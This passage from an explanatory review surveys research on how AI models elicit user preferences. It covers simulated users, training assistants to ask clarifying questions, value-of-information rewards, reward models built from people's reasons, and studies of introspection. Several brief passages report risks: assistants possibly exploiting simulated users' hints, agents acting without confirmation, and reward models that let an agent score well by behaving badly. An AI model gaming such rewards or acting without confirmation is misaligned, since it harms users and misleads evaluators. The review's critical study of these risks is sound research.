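Human studies are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated users, each with a persona. For news, the persona was a short biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. For the bread questions, it was a moral outlook, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism, and for email, it was an exact pattern that valid addresses had to match. The simulated users had a limit of five queries because a time limit means little for a machine.

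The methods that worked better with simulated users generally worked better with people too in the news and email domains, but not in the bread domain. The researchers suggest that describing a simulated user with one line about an ethical theory may leave out too much of how people reason about morality. A strict utilitarian is also more consistent than most people who would call themselves utilitarians.

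Even in the successful cases, the simulations only ranked the methods in roughly the right order, with at most six methods per domain. This doesn't show that a persona can predict what a particular person will say. Later work still relies heavily on simulation. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains models to ask questions, uses conversations generated by GPT-4 and notes that real ones could differ.

### Newer models and later studies

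For the ICLR version, Li and colleagues repeated part of the news experiment with Mixtral, one of the best openly available models in early 2024. It performed about as well as GPT-4 at both asking questions and making predictions. It also tended to keep asking about the first topic that came up. One participant mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction and then got more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in an emergency.

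*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) describes a similar failure in a smaller model from the same company. In a conversation about restaurants, Mistral-7B-Instruct moved to specific dishes after one turn and stayed on them. Claude-3.5-Haiku started with general questions, which revealed sooner that the user avoided spicy food.

The researchers also had GPT-4o make predictions from the conversations that GPT-4 had conducted. Open questions still beat every alternative in the news domain, but the email results were weaker, partly because of misreadings like the one about the full stop.

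Some of the same researchers ran new human experiments on news, again with GPT-4, in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024). They recruited about 40 people for each combination of questions and predictor, and asked them to choose between pairs of *New York Times* articles. When a language model made the predictions, open questions far outperformed questions that offered two options. This supports the original news result with new participants, although some of them complained that the model repeated itself or seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

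The best results came from a hybrid that combines GPT-4 with the mathematics used for the robot. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, an algorithm chooses comparisons by information gain, and GPT-4 turns each comparison into a readable question. A Bradley-Terry model then learns a weight for each feature from people's answers. It predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, so a language model may be good at finding out what matters to someone but poor at judging how much each thing matters.

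People have trouble with this too. When Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted their choices poorly. Participants may still have ordered the features correctly, because a ranking can't show that the first feature matters ten times as much as the second. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) found the same weakness in language models, in tests with simulated people looking for flats to rent. When a model set the weights itself after an interview, they worked less well than one fixed starting point for everybody. It worked better to have the model only rank the features and then to draw the weights at random, with a wider spread for features near the top.

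The nearest test with recent models had less encouraging results, though it addressed a different question. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had DeepSeek models interview 46 adults for about an hour each on ten broad psychological topics. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 predicted their answers from the transcripts. Its accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up question, questions tailored to their earlier answers helped no more than a fixed set.

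Another language model then audited 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. No human checked these verdicts, but a second model largely agreed. The interviews seem to have collected general descriptions of people's values, which rarely settle a particular dilemma.

In GATE, questions about stealing bread did significantly better than no information, but not significantly better than written instructions. Su and colleagues cite GATE as an earlier case in which questions brought no significant gain on moral matters, which is true only of the comparison with written instructions. The two studies differ in many ways, but much of the contrast may come from how closely the questions matched the test. GATE asked people about stealing bread and tested them on the same subject, while Su and colleagues'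 hour-long interviews ranged over a person's life and the test used dilemmas they had never discussed. Su and colleagues therefore recommend asking about short scenarios that resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their fixed follow-up questions were already a step in that direction but did not improve accuracy, so they think the scenarios would have to be closer still.

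## Training an assistant to ask about what a request left out

In GATE, the model asked questions because it was instructed to. A general assistant has to decide whether to ask or answer, and ordinary preference labels can teach it not to ask. Suppose a labeller compares two replies to an ambiguous request, one that answers it and one that asks what the user meant. The answer may rest on a wrong guess, but it looks complete, while the question doesn't yet give the user anything. If labellers prefer the answer, the reward model learns to give questions low scores, and the assistant learns to avoid them.

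Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots so often assume one reading of a request. The evidence is indirect. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite earlier work that linked RLHF to fewer follow-up questions, but that correlation doesn't show that the labels are the cause.

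One way around the problem is to have the model imitate good behaviour. *Assistance with large language models* fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly and to ask about vague ones, and its answers were more accurate than those of a baseline that couldn't ask. But imitation requires someone to decide in advance which questions are worth asking.

### Judging a question by the answers that follow

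Zhang and colleagues propose that labellers wait to judge a clarifying question until they have replied to it and read the assistant's next answer. They then judge whether the exchange gave them what they wanted. The resulting double-turn preference label covers two turns by the assistant instead of one. Several people label each request according to their own reading of it, and the preferred response is the one that satisfies the most people.

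Suppose five people ask when the football season starts. Three mean association football and two mean American football. A direct answer about association football satisfies three people. Asking "Which kind of football do you mean?" can satisfy all five if the assistant then gets both dates right. If the assistant instead asks "Do you want the exact date?", it still has to guess the sport, so it satisfies three people at best. This ties with the direct answer, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer to discourage unnecessary questions.

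They tested the idea with simulated labellers. The requests came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches that up to five annotators had answered, and from AmbigQA, which adds the answers to other possible readings. For each recorded answer, a language model played a user looking for that answer and replied to the assistant's question. The test set had 1,960 searches, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with 3.7 correct answers each on average.

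The researchers trained three small language models and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it found. The maximum score is 100.

| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after further training on single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
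| Asks, after further training on double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn preferences came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. Its scores improved Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and made Llama 3 slightly worse, whereas the double-turn labels improved all three.

The simulated users may have inflated these gains. Llama 3's score also rose from 31.2 to 42.9 on searches with only one correct answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated user could see the correct answer when it replied. In the evaluation, the researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain strong hints. Someone who searches for a fact usually doesn't know it, so they can't give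 such hints. Double-turn labels favour any question that leads to the right answer, so they would also favour questions that elicit hints.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. It asked in 56% to 61% of cases, and its F1 fell between those for always answering and always asking. With Llama 2, its choices matched the human labels of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% for choosing at random. A separate classifier matched those labels 59.0% of the time, but following its choices led to slightly worse answers. Human judgments of ambiguity are evidently a poor guide to whether this model benefits from asking, which only helps if the model can use the reply.

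### Practice conversations with simulated people

Andukuri and colleagues apply a similar idea to open-ended requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 generates a persona and writes an ideal answer for that person. A small model that isn't given the persona then asks up to three questions, and another model replies in character. The researchers generate ten such conversations, keep the one that makes the ideal answer most probable, and train the small model on it. They built 25,500 combinations of persona and request. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's on 72% of tasks, but the best figures fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. The trained model had apparently learned to make better use of the replies as well as to ask better questions, because when the original model wrote the answers from the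 trained model's conversations, those answers won at most 57% of the time.

*TO-GATE* also trains the model on the worst of the ten conversations, so that it learns which questions to avoid. The trained model beat the untrained one in 83% of comparisons, again judged by GPT-4, while STaR-GATE won 74% in the same test. The 83% is the average of TO-GATE's win rates with the two answers in each order, which were 90% and 76%. Averaging removes the order bias from the comparison, but the judge is still a language model assessing what would suit a fictional person.

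*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google, 2025) starts from a complete profile of someone's taste in films. A language model writes a question about each item, and the researchers delete the items one by one, beginning with the most specific. They then train a model to take a partial profile and ask the question that would restore the next missing item. The model learns to ask about genres before directors, and the researchers report that it recovers profiles better than it did before training. If the profile doesn't cover a question, the simulated user replies "I don't know", and the researchers assume this person has no preference.

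### What an answer is worth

These methods reward questions that lead to a good result, but people will answer only so many. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore want an assistant to ask first about whatever would improve the result most. They use a concept from decision theory called the value of information. It compares the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer with the best it can expect now:

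Value of a question = average over possible answers of (best expected utility after the answer) − best expected utility now

Utility is a number for how good the result is for the person. Suppose Anna asks for a picture of a bat for a birthday card. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she means the animal and a 40% chance that she means a cricket bat. The right picture has a utility of 1 and the wrong one has a utility of 0. Without asking, the assistant should draw the animal, for an expected utility of 0.6. If it asks and Anna's reply makes clear which bat she means, it will draw the right picture, for a utility of 1. Asking therefore raises the expected utility by 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

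A question is worth less if the assistant might misunderstand the reply. If there is a 20% chance that it misunderstands Anna, following her reply gives an expected utility of 0.8, so the question is worth 0.2. If the chance is 40%, the question is worth nothing, because even after hearing "cricket" the assistant would consider the two readings equally likely and have no reason to change its plan.

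The assistant should also weigh the gain from asking against Anna's time and annoyance. If these amount to a loss of 0.1, a decisive question is worth asking at 60:40, where it gains 0.4. At 95:5 it gains only 0.05, so the assistant should just draw the animal.

The value of information measures how much an answer would improve the outcome, rather than how much it would reduce uncertainty, as the robot's information gain did. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both answers may be equally uncertain, but the table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

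An assistant can't calculate this for every possible question, because the person's utility is unknown and there are too many questions. M R and colleagues instead train the assistant by trial and error, with the missing information available only to the training program.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

The researchers chose image generation because image requests routinely leave things out, very detailed descriptions of images already exist, and the finished picture can be inspected. They started with DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each. The researchers kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details and used 290 of them for training.

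The program hides between one and fifteen details from each description, favoring important ones. Gemini then rewrites the rest as a short request. One request is for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a large pole, seen from below, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that the horse and buggy face right, and that the sky is blue.

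The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. During training, it can ask one question for each hidden detail. Gemini plays the user and sees the full description, but is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks. If the description doesn't settle a question, the simulated user says it has no preference. If a question is too general, it replies, "Ask me about one specific thing."

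After the questions, the assistant writes its own full description of the picture. Gemini checks which hidden details appear in it, and the assistant's reward is its recovered utility:

Recovered utility = total weight of the hidden details recovered ÷ total weight of all hidden details

The weights can reflect each detail's importance. Gemini gave the horse and buggy a weight of 0.9, out of a total of 5.4 for the eight hidden details, so recovering only the horse and buggy would give a reward of 0.9 ÷ 5.4, or about 17%. In training, the researchers weighted every detail equally, so the reward was the share of hidden details recovered, which in this case would be one eighth, or 12.5%. The choice of weights hardly affected the results, and the assistants ranked the same either way.

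Neither version covers the furniture catalogue case, though. Gemini's weights estimate how much the image would change if a detail were different. They don't depend on what the picture is for, because the descriptions don't mention a purpose. The assistant therefore learns which details people tend to include when they describe photographs, which may not be the details a particular user cares about.

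The program runs 32 dialogues for each request and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each dialogue's own reward, and the difference is the group-centred advantage. Suppose there are eight hidden details and only four dialogues:

| Dialogue | Details recovered | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.750 | +0.375 |
| B | 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
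| D | 1 | 0.125 | −0.250 |

The average reward is 0.375. Training makes the questions and the final description in dialogue A more likely, makes those in C and D less likely, and has no effect on those in B. Subtracting the average also cancels out the reward for easy guesses. Guessing the blue sky in all four dialogues would have added 0.125 to every reward and to the average, so the advantages would be the same as if the sky hadn't counted.

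This reward needs no human preference labels and no reward model fitted to them. It resembles a rubric that the program generates separately for each request, with the hidden details as its criteria. However, somebody must already have written down the full intention.

### Results with simulated users

M R and colleagues tested the assistants on 78 descriptions kept out of training. With one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%.

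The trained assistant's improvement depended on the dialogue, not on better guesses about what pictures usually contain. When the researchers had both assistants write descriptions without asking questions, the untrained one recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%. Training adjusted both the questions and the final description, so the improvement may have come from asking better questions, using the answers better, or both. The test doesn't separate these effects, a distinction that mattered in STaR-GATE.

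When the assistants could decide when to stop asking questions, the trained ones asked too few. They could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, but on average they asked fewer than one per detail and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. This isn't surprising, since they had never had to make that decision in training.

The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who stopped answering at a random point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But with impatient users and a fixed number of questions, it recovered 65.9% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

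The trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained assistant's. A long question can cover several things, which could make a limit on the number of questions less meaningful. M R and colleagues had Gemini audit 667 of the simulated user's answers to the assistant trained with patient users. In 31% of them, the user revealed two or more hidden details, although its instructions were to give only the most relevant one. The user almost never volunteered a detail on an unrelated subject. But for 81% of the details it revealed, the assistant had asked only about the general topic, such as the background, without naming the specific property.

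The researchers conclude that the assistant didn't simply exploit the simulated user. That seems right, since asking about the background is sensible and a real person might also mention several things in reply. Still, part of the assistant's skill is getting longer answers. When the assistants chose how much to ask, adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the texts shrank the trained assistants' advantage to between 6 and 17 percentage points. This adjustment probably removes some of the real benefit too, because a good question often gets a longer answer.

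### Results with 76 people

The preregistered user study had 76 participants, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image as close to it as possible. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. An image model drew the picture after the questions ended. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one, in random order. They earned $12 an hour and could receive a $2 bonus for close matches.

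The trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained one. The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts and images into lists of numbers that are close together when the contents are alike. The final image was more similar to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request, by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. For the written descriptions, the gains were 0.0350 with the trained assistant and 0.0177 with the untrained one. These differences were statistically significant, with or without adjusting for the number of questions.

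The gains are small in absolute terms, on a scale where identical items score 1. The trained assistant's advantage on the written descriptions was about 0.017 with people, compared with 0.157 in the simulation with a patient user and a fixed number of questions. People's first requests already had a median length of 74 words, which left less for the assistant to find out, and they answered far fewer questions than the simulated users did. Nobody rated the finished images, so the study doesn't show whether a person would notice the improvement.

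Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. Rounds took 439.9 seconds with the trained assistant instead of 533.7, because it stopped asking questions sooner. Among rounds with the same number of questions, those with the trained assistant took an estimated two seconds longer, with a standard error of 31 seconds, so there was no detectable difference. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, and its conversations averaged 266.8 words, compared with 194.5 for the untrained assistant.

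M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had told the assistant enough. The better results fit that explanation, but people may also have stopped because long questions are tiring. The researchers didn't ask participants about effort or satisfaction, and they acknowledge that fewer questions don't necessarily mean less mental work.

The untrained assistant was also a weak baseline. One of its questions was "What time of day is it during daylight?" The trained assistant tended to ask what specific details the background or foreground should include. A larger model, or the same model with better instructions, might have asked for such details without the training, but the study didn't include either.

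### People who have not decided

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so if the assistant asked about the background, they only had to describe what they saw. This resembles the case of Anna's solicitor, where Anna knows the answer but didn't think to mention it. The study shows that training can help with such omissions, even when people have strong reasons to be thorough. It doesn't show what happens when the answer doesn't exist yet, as with the letter from Anna's friend.

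The simulated users had complete intentions too. This assumption is standard in the field, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes it explicit by including "You know what you meant" in the simulated user's instructions. When the background information doesn't answer a question, the simulated user has to reply that the question is irrelevant. A real person might hesitate, ask to see some options, or make up an answer to be helpful.

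Suppose the assistant asks Anna whether letters from friends belong at the top of her inbox, and she says yes on the spot. A training program that treats her reply as part of a fixed intention would count this as a success. But if she would have been just as happy with the letters further down, the question had no value and took up her time. The question might also have made her start to care, which would change her utility. The value of information is her expected utility when the assistant has the answer minus her expected utility when it doesn't. This formula assumes that the assistant learns about her utility without changing it. If the question changes what she wants, the two expected utilities no longer measure the same thing.

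Kim and colleagues' simulated users are an exception to the usual design because their wants were vague at first. But they discovered what they wanted by following rules that the researchers had written, so they can't show how real people make up their minds. Data for more realistic simulations is also scarce. *MIMESIS* (2026) points out that ordinary conversation logs contain what people wrote but seldom why. It therefore trained its simulated users partly on conversations in which people had also reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies.

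Even when the intention is complete, a poor simulated user can spoil the training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes training the same assistant with three different models in the role of the user. The assistant asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests when trained with GPT-4o, 86% with a model of 7 billion parameters, and 46% with one of 3 billion. The researchers explain the drop by noting that the smallest model sometimes gave answers that contradicted its assigned intention, so good questions went unrewarded.

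Training with simulated users can also encourage an assistant to act too soon. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies people who describe their needs incompletely, often those with the least technical experience. It reports that agents acted without confirmation after training and warns that this could harm such people in real use.

M R and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing, or who want the assistant to make some of the decisions. They hope that questions will encourage people to examine what they want, but a task that involves copying a photograph can't show whether they do. A better test would let people request pictures for their own purposes, with no reference on the screen, and ask them some days later whether they still liked the result. It would also need a comparison group that received pictures without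 being asked questions, because people may grow attached to whatever they are given.

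## Reward models built from judged examples and the reasons people give

Nobody can look up what counts as respectful behaviour, and people who use the word confidently may still have to work out what they mean by it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system meant to help with this. It shows a person examples of behaviour, asks for a judgement and a reason each time, and turns the conversation into a reward model for that person alone.

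### The dialogue

The main test takes place on a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and rubbish. Four simulated farmers each own a quarter of the grid as an orchard. The blue farmer earns a reward for picking apples and nothing for collecting rubbish. The person watches short videos and decides whether the blue farmer treats the three grey farmers with respect.

The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes into clusters of similar behaviour and shows the person the most typical episode from each, so that a handful of examples can cover very different behaviour. For each example, the person explains in one to three sentences whether the farmer acts respectfully.

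GPT-4 Turbo then reads these explanations and a text version of each episode, and guesses which features the person is using. It might write that the person seems to care whether the farmer stays in its own orchard, and suggest that they could also consider whether it picks up rubbish or steals apples. The person replies to both the guess and the suggestions, and can explain the first examples again if they change their mind. The suggestions can bring up features that the examples missed, since a person who has seen no theft is unlikely to mention it.

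In the last stage, the system applies a first version of the reward model to a separate set of episodes and asks the person about the episode the model is least certain about. It adds the person's new explanation and repeats this until the model is certain enough about every episode. To save time, the researchers allowed only one such round in their studies, and at most one return to the first examples.

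### A language model as the reward model

This reward model is a language model with a long prompt, and it needs no training of its own. The prompt contains a key to the symbols on the grid, what the person has said, and a text description of a new episode. The model outputs 1 if the behaviour fits the person's idea of respect and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike a comparison, this output can record that an episode is bad. The model also receives the whole episode, so it can apply a rule about the order of events, such as clearing up rubbish before picking apples.

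To measure uncertainty, the system uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It compares the probability of "respectful" with that of "disrespectful". Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later version of the study, give the formula:

Uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

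An episode with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02. An episode with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90, so the system would ask about it first.

Unlike the robot's information gain, this formula doesn't account for how hard the question is for the person, so it may select a borderline episode that the person can't judge either. It also gives the system no reason to ask about an episode if the model is confident but wrong about it.

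### What respect meant to 21 people

Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people from the University of Waterloo, who talked to the system for 16 minutes on average and then labelled the same 50 episodes. The researchers tested the reward models on 20 of these episodes and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the episodes the person called respectful and its accuracy on those the person called disrespectful. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

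The personal reward models scored 68% on average, compared with 59% for a language model given people's explanations but not the reflective part of the conversation (p = 0.002). Small neural networks trained separately for each person on 30 labels also scored 59%. A single network trained on all 630 labels scored 48%.

The single network probably failed because people meant different things by respect. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations, including whether the farmer entered an orchard while its owner was away and whether the farmer was only returning a neighbour's bad behaviour. One person used a single feature and three people used seven. Only one pair relied on the same set. On average, two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used. Fleiss' kappa for their labels was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 means everyone always agrees.

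In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine collection. The personal reward models predicted 65% of decisions, compared with 53% without reflection, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 to 27 percentage points (p = 0.05). People agreed with each other more than in the first study, with a kappa of 0.46. Simple networks did better than the dialogue, reaching 79% when trained on one person's decisions and 77% when trained on everyone's. However, they had 30 examples per person, while the dialogue used six, and they received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree and have time to judge only a few examples.

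The cause of the gain over the version without reflection is less clear. The 2024 paper says this version used only explanations from the first batch of examples, so it also lacked the later example chosen for uncertainty. In 2025, Blair and colleagues described it as including both kinds of examples. If the 2024 description is correct, the gain combines the effects of reflection and an extra explained example.

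A bigger problem is that people labelled the test episodes after the conversation, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If someone adopts the suggestion about rubbish, it affects their labels and also appears in the reward model's prompt. The version without reflection has only their older explanations, so it has to predict the judgements of someone who has since changed their mind. *Arguments that Alter Minds* gives a reason to take this seriously.

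In a 2025 study, arguments written by GPT-4o for or against an answer to a common-sense question changed how plausible people rated the answer.

Blair and colleagues welcome such changes. In their later paper, they argue that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations and need reflection to do it well. Encouraging reflection is sensible for someone like Anna, who has never considered where her friend's letter belongs. But the study can't distinguish considered views from suggestions people have picked up. A better test would randomly assign people different suggestions and have them label the episodes again some weeks later.

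The researchers also didn't train a farmer with these reward models. They cite earlier work in which agents were about as accurate as the reward models used to train them. Even so, a reward model that makes this many mistakes gives an agent many chances to score well by behaving badly.

### What a reason adds to a choice

Reasons can make a few examples more informative, because a single choice fits many reward functions. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with someone gathering mushrooms who picks mushroom A, which is green, pleasant-smelling and heavy, over mushroom B, which is brown, odourless and light.

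Let c, s and w stand for how much the person values A's colour, smell and weight over B's. Each is 1 if they prefer A's, 0 if they don't care, and −1 if they prefer B's. This gives 27 possible reward functions. The choice of A shows only that c + s + w is greater than 0, which is true of ten of them. The person may love green mushrooms and care about nothing else, or may dislike green but choose A for its smell and weight.

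Now the person adds that they chose A for its colour. Peng and colleagues' algorithm infers that the choice would have been the same if the two mushrooms had exchanged smells, weights or both, and it adds these three comparisons to the data:

| Preferred mushroom | Rejected mushroom | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Green, pleasant, heavy | Brown, odourless, light | c + s + w > 0 |
| Green, odourless, heavy | Brown, pleasant, light | c − s + w > 0 |
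| Green, pleasant, light | Brown, odourless, heavy | c + s − w > 0 |
| Green, odourless, light | Brown, pleasant, heavy | c − s − w > 0 |

Only one of the 27 reward functions satisfies all four conditions, the one in which the person likes green and is indifferent to smell and weight. If the values can also be 2 and −2, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the choice alone leaves 53 of the 125 functions and the reason leaves six. In four of those six, smell or weight still matters a little.

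The added comparisons go beyond what the person said, because they imply that the difference in colour outweighs the other two differences combined. That may be false for someone who meant only that colour mattered most. Peng and colleagues did choose the more cautious of two options, swapping only the values found in the pair being compared rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

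Their full method also asks about features, for example whether the person prefers A's colour or B's. In simulations with six features, it learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task with descriptions written by real people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features.

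Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of query. The full method again produced the best reward models, and people who used it did not report significantly more frustration than those who only made choices. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference. The group that compared features without describing them did take longer and found the task harder.

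The researchers had given these participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness from it, so the reasons were part of the instructions. The study shows that people can pass on a reason they already know, but it provides no evidence that they know the reasons for their own choices.

Reasons may also help partly by narrowing down the options, which other methods can do too. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared the behaviour of trained agents without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to the comparisons used in training raised the agents' preference rate from 33.1% to 65.4% in one setting and from 23.1% to 66.6% in another. But comparisons combined with regularisation, a penalty that constrains the learned reward, reached 68.3% and 81.8%, about the same as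 the full method.

### Sentences that a person can correct

Blair and colleagues' system guesses at a person's reasons in conversation. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) instead convert a statistical preference model's inferences into sentences that the person can correct. Their model represents each option as 4,096 numbers, so a vast range of explanations can fit a few choices. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a name early in the alphabet, but a standard preference model lacks that common sense.

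The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing either option in 100 sample pairs, then condense them into ten named dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth, humour and action. The language model also judged which of two options ranked higher on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these judgements into scores. A regression then found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicted each score, so the preference model had to learn only ten weights per person.

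In the experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, while the others also saw three sentences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some could keep or delete each sentence, and others could change its level, which for films ranged from "prefer to skip" to "love". The algorithm averaged these responses and pulled the learned weights towards the average.

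The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other choices. Without any edits, the ten named dimensions beat ten random ones by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The edits had smaller and less consistent effects, which depended on how strongly the algorithm trusted them:

| Type of edit | Change with tuned settings | Change with the settings used live |
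|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) |

The researchers chose the settings for the tuned results using data from other participants, so the test is fair. But a developer would need a pilot study to choose these settings for each new subject, and without one should expect results closer to the right-hand column. The edits helped most after only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated.

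People in all four groups preferred the summary of their tastes that took their edits into account. This preference was clear even among people who kept or deleted sentences about films, whose edits did not improve accuracy. They may have preferred it simply because they recognised their own corrections. Someone's approval of a description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

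As in GATE, the scoring treats people's choices as correct. If someone deletes the sentence about loving action films and then picks three more action films, the deletion counts against the method, even if they want to watch fewer.

### Whether people know why they chose

In an influential 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their behaviour and often make up plausible explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this for the kind of choice relevant to reward models. People made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported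 weights.

The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

A person could achieve this by remembering their choices and inferring the weights from them. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than people's own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their reasons that others can't infer from their choices.

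These results support asking for reasons, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers listed the attributes in advance and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Blair and colleagues' participants had to describe, in their own words, features that nobody had listed. One of them admitted to using "vibes" for three or four of the hardest car dilemmas. If a system demands an explanation for every choice, people may invent some. People have defended choices they hadn't made after researchers secretly swapped them for the real ones.

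People asked to explain a judgement may sometimes have no preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer labelling questions without having a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency can also have other causes, such as carelessness. But when an answer is arbitrary, giving a reason for it would only make it look more considered.

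The accuracy of people's stated reasons also varied widely in Morris and colleagues' studies, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's ratings of their own self-insight didn't predict it, so a developer can't identify the reliable reporters by asking them how well they know themselves. Comparing their reasons with their choices would work better, but Morris and colleagues used 100 choices per person to do that, and the main advantage of collecting reasons is that a developer needs only a handful of choices.

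## Confirming test cases before accepting code: TiCoder

People who can't explain a preference accurately may still recognise a wrong result. This is especially useful in programming, because a computer can check code against an example that a person has approved. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, has a language model write several versions of a program, asks the programmer about a few inputs and outputs, and discards the versions that conflict with the answers.

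Even a short request can have two readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. The two programs return the same result on a list without repeats, so testing them on one wouldn't reveal a misreading. With a list that has repeats, the programmer can spot a misreading from the output, without having foreseen it or read any code.

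### How TiCoder chooses its questions

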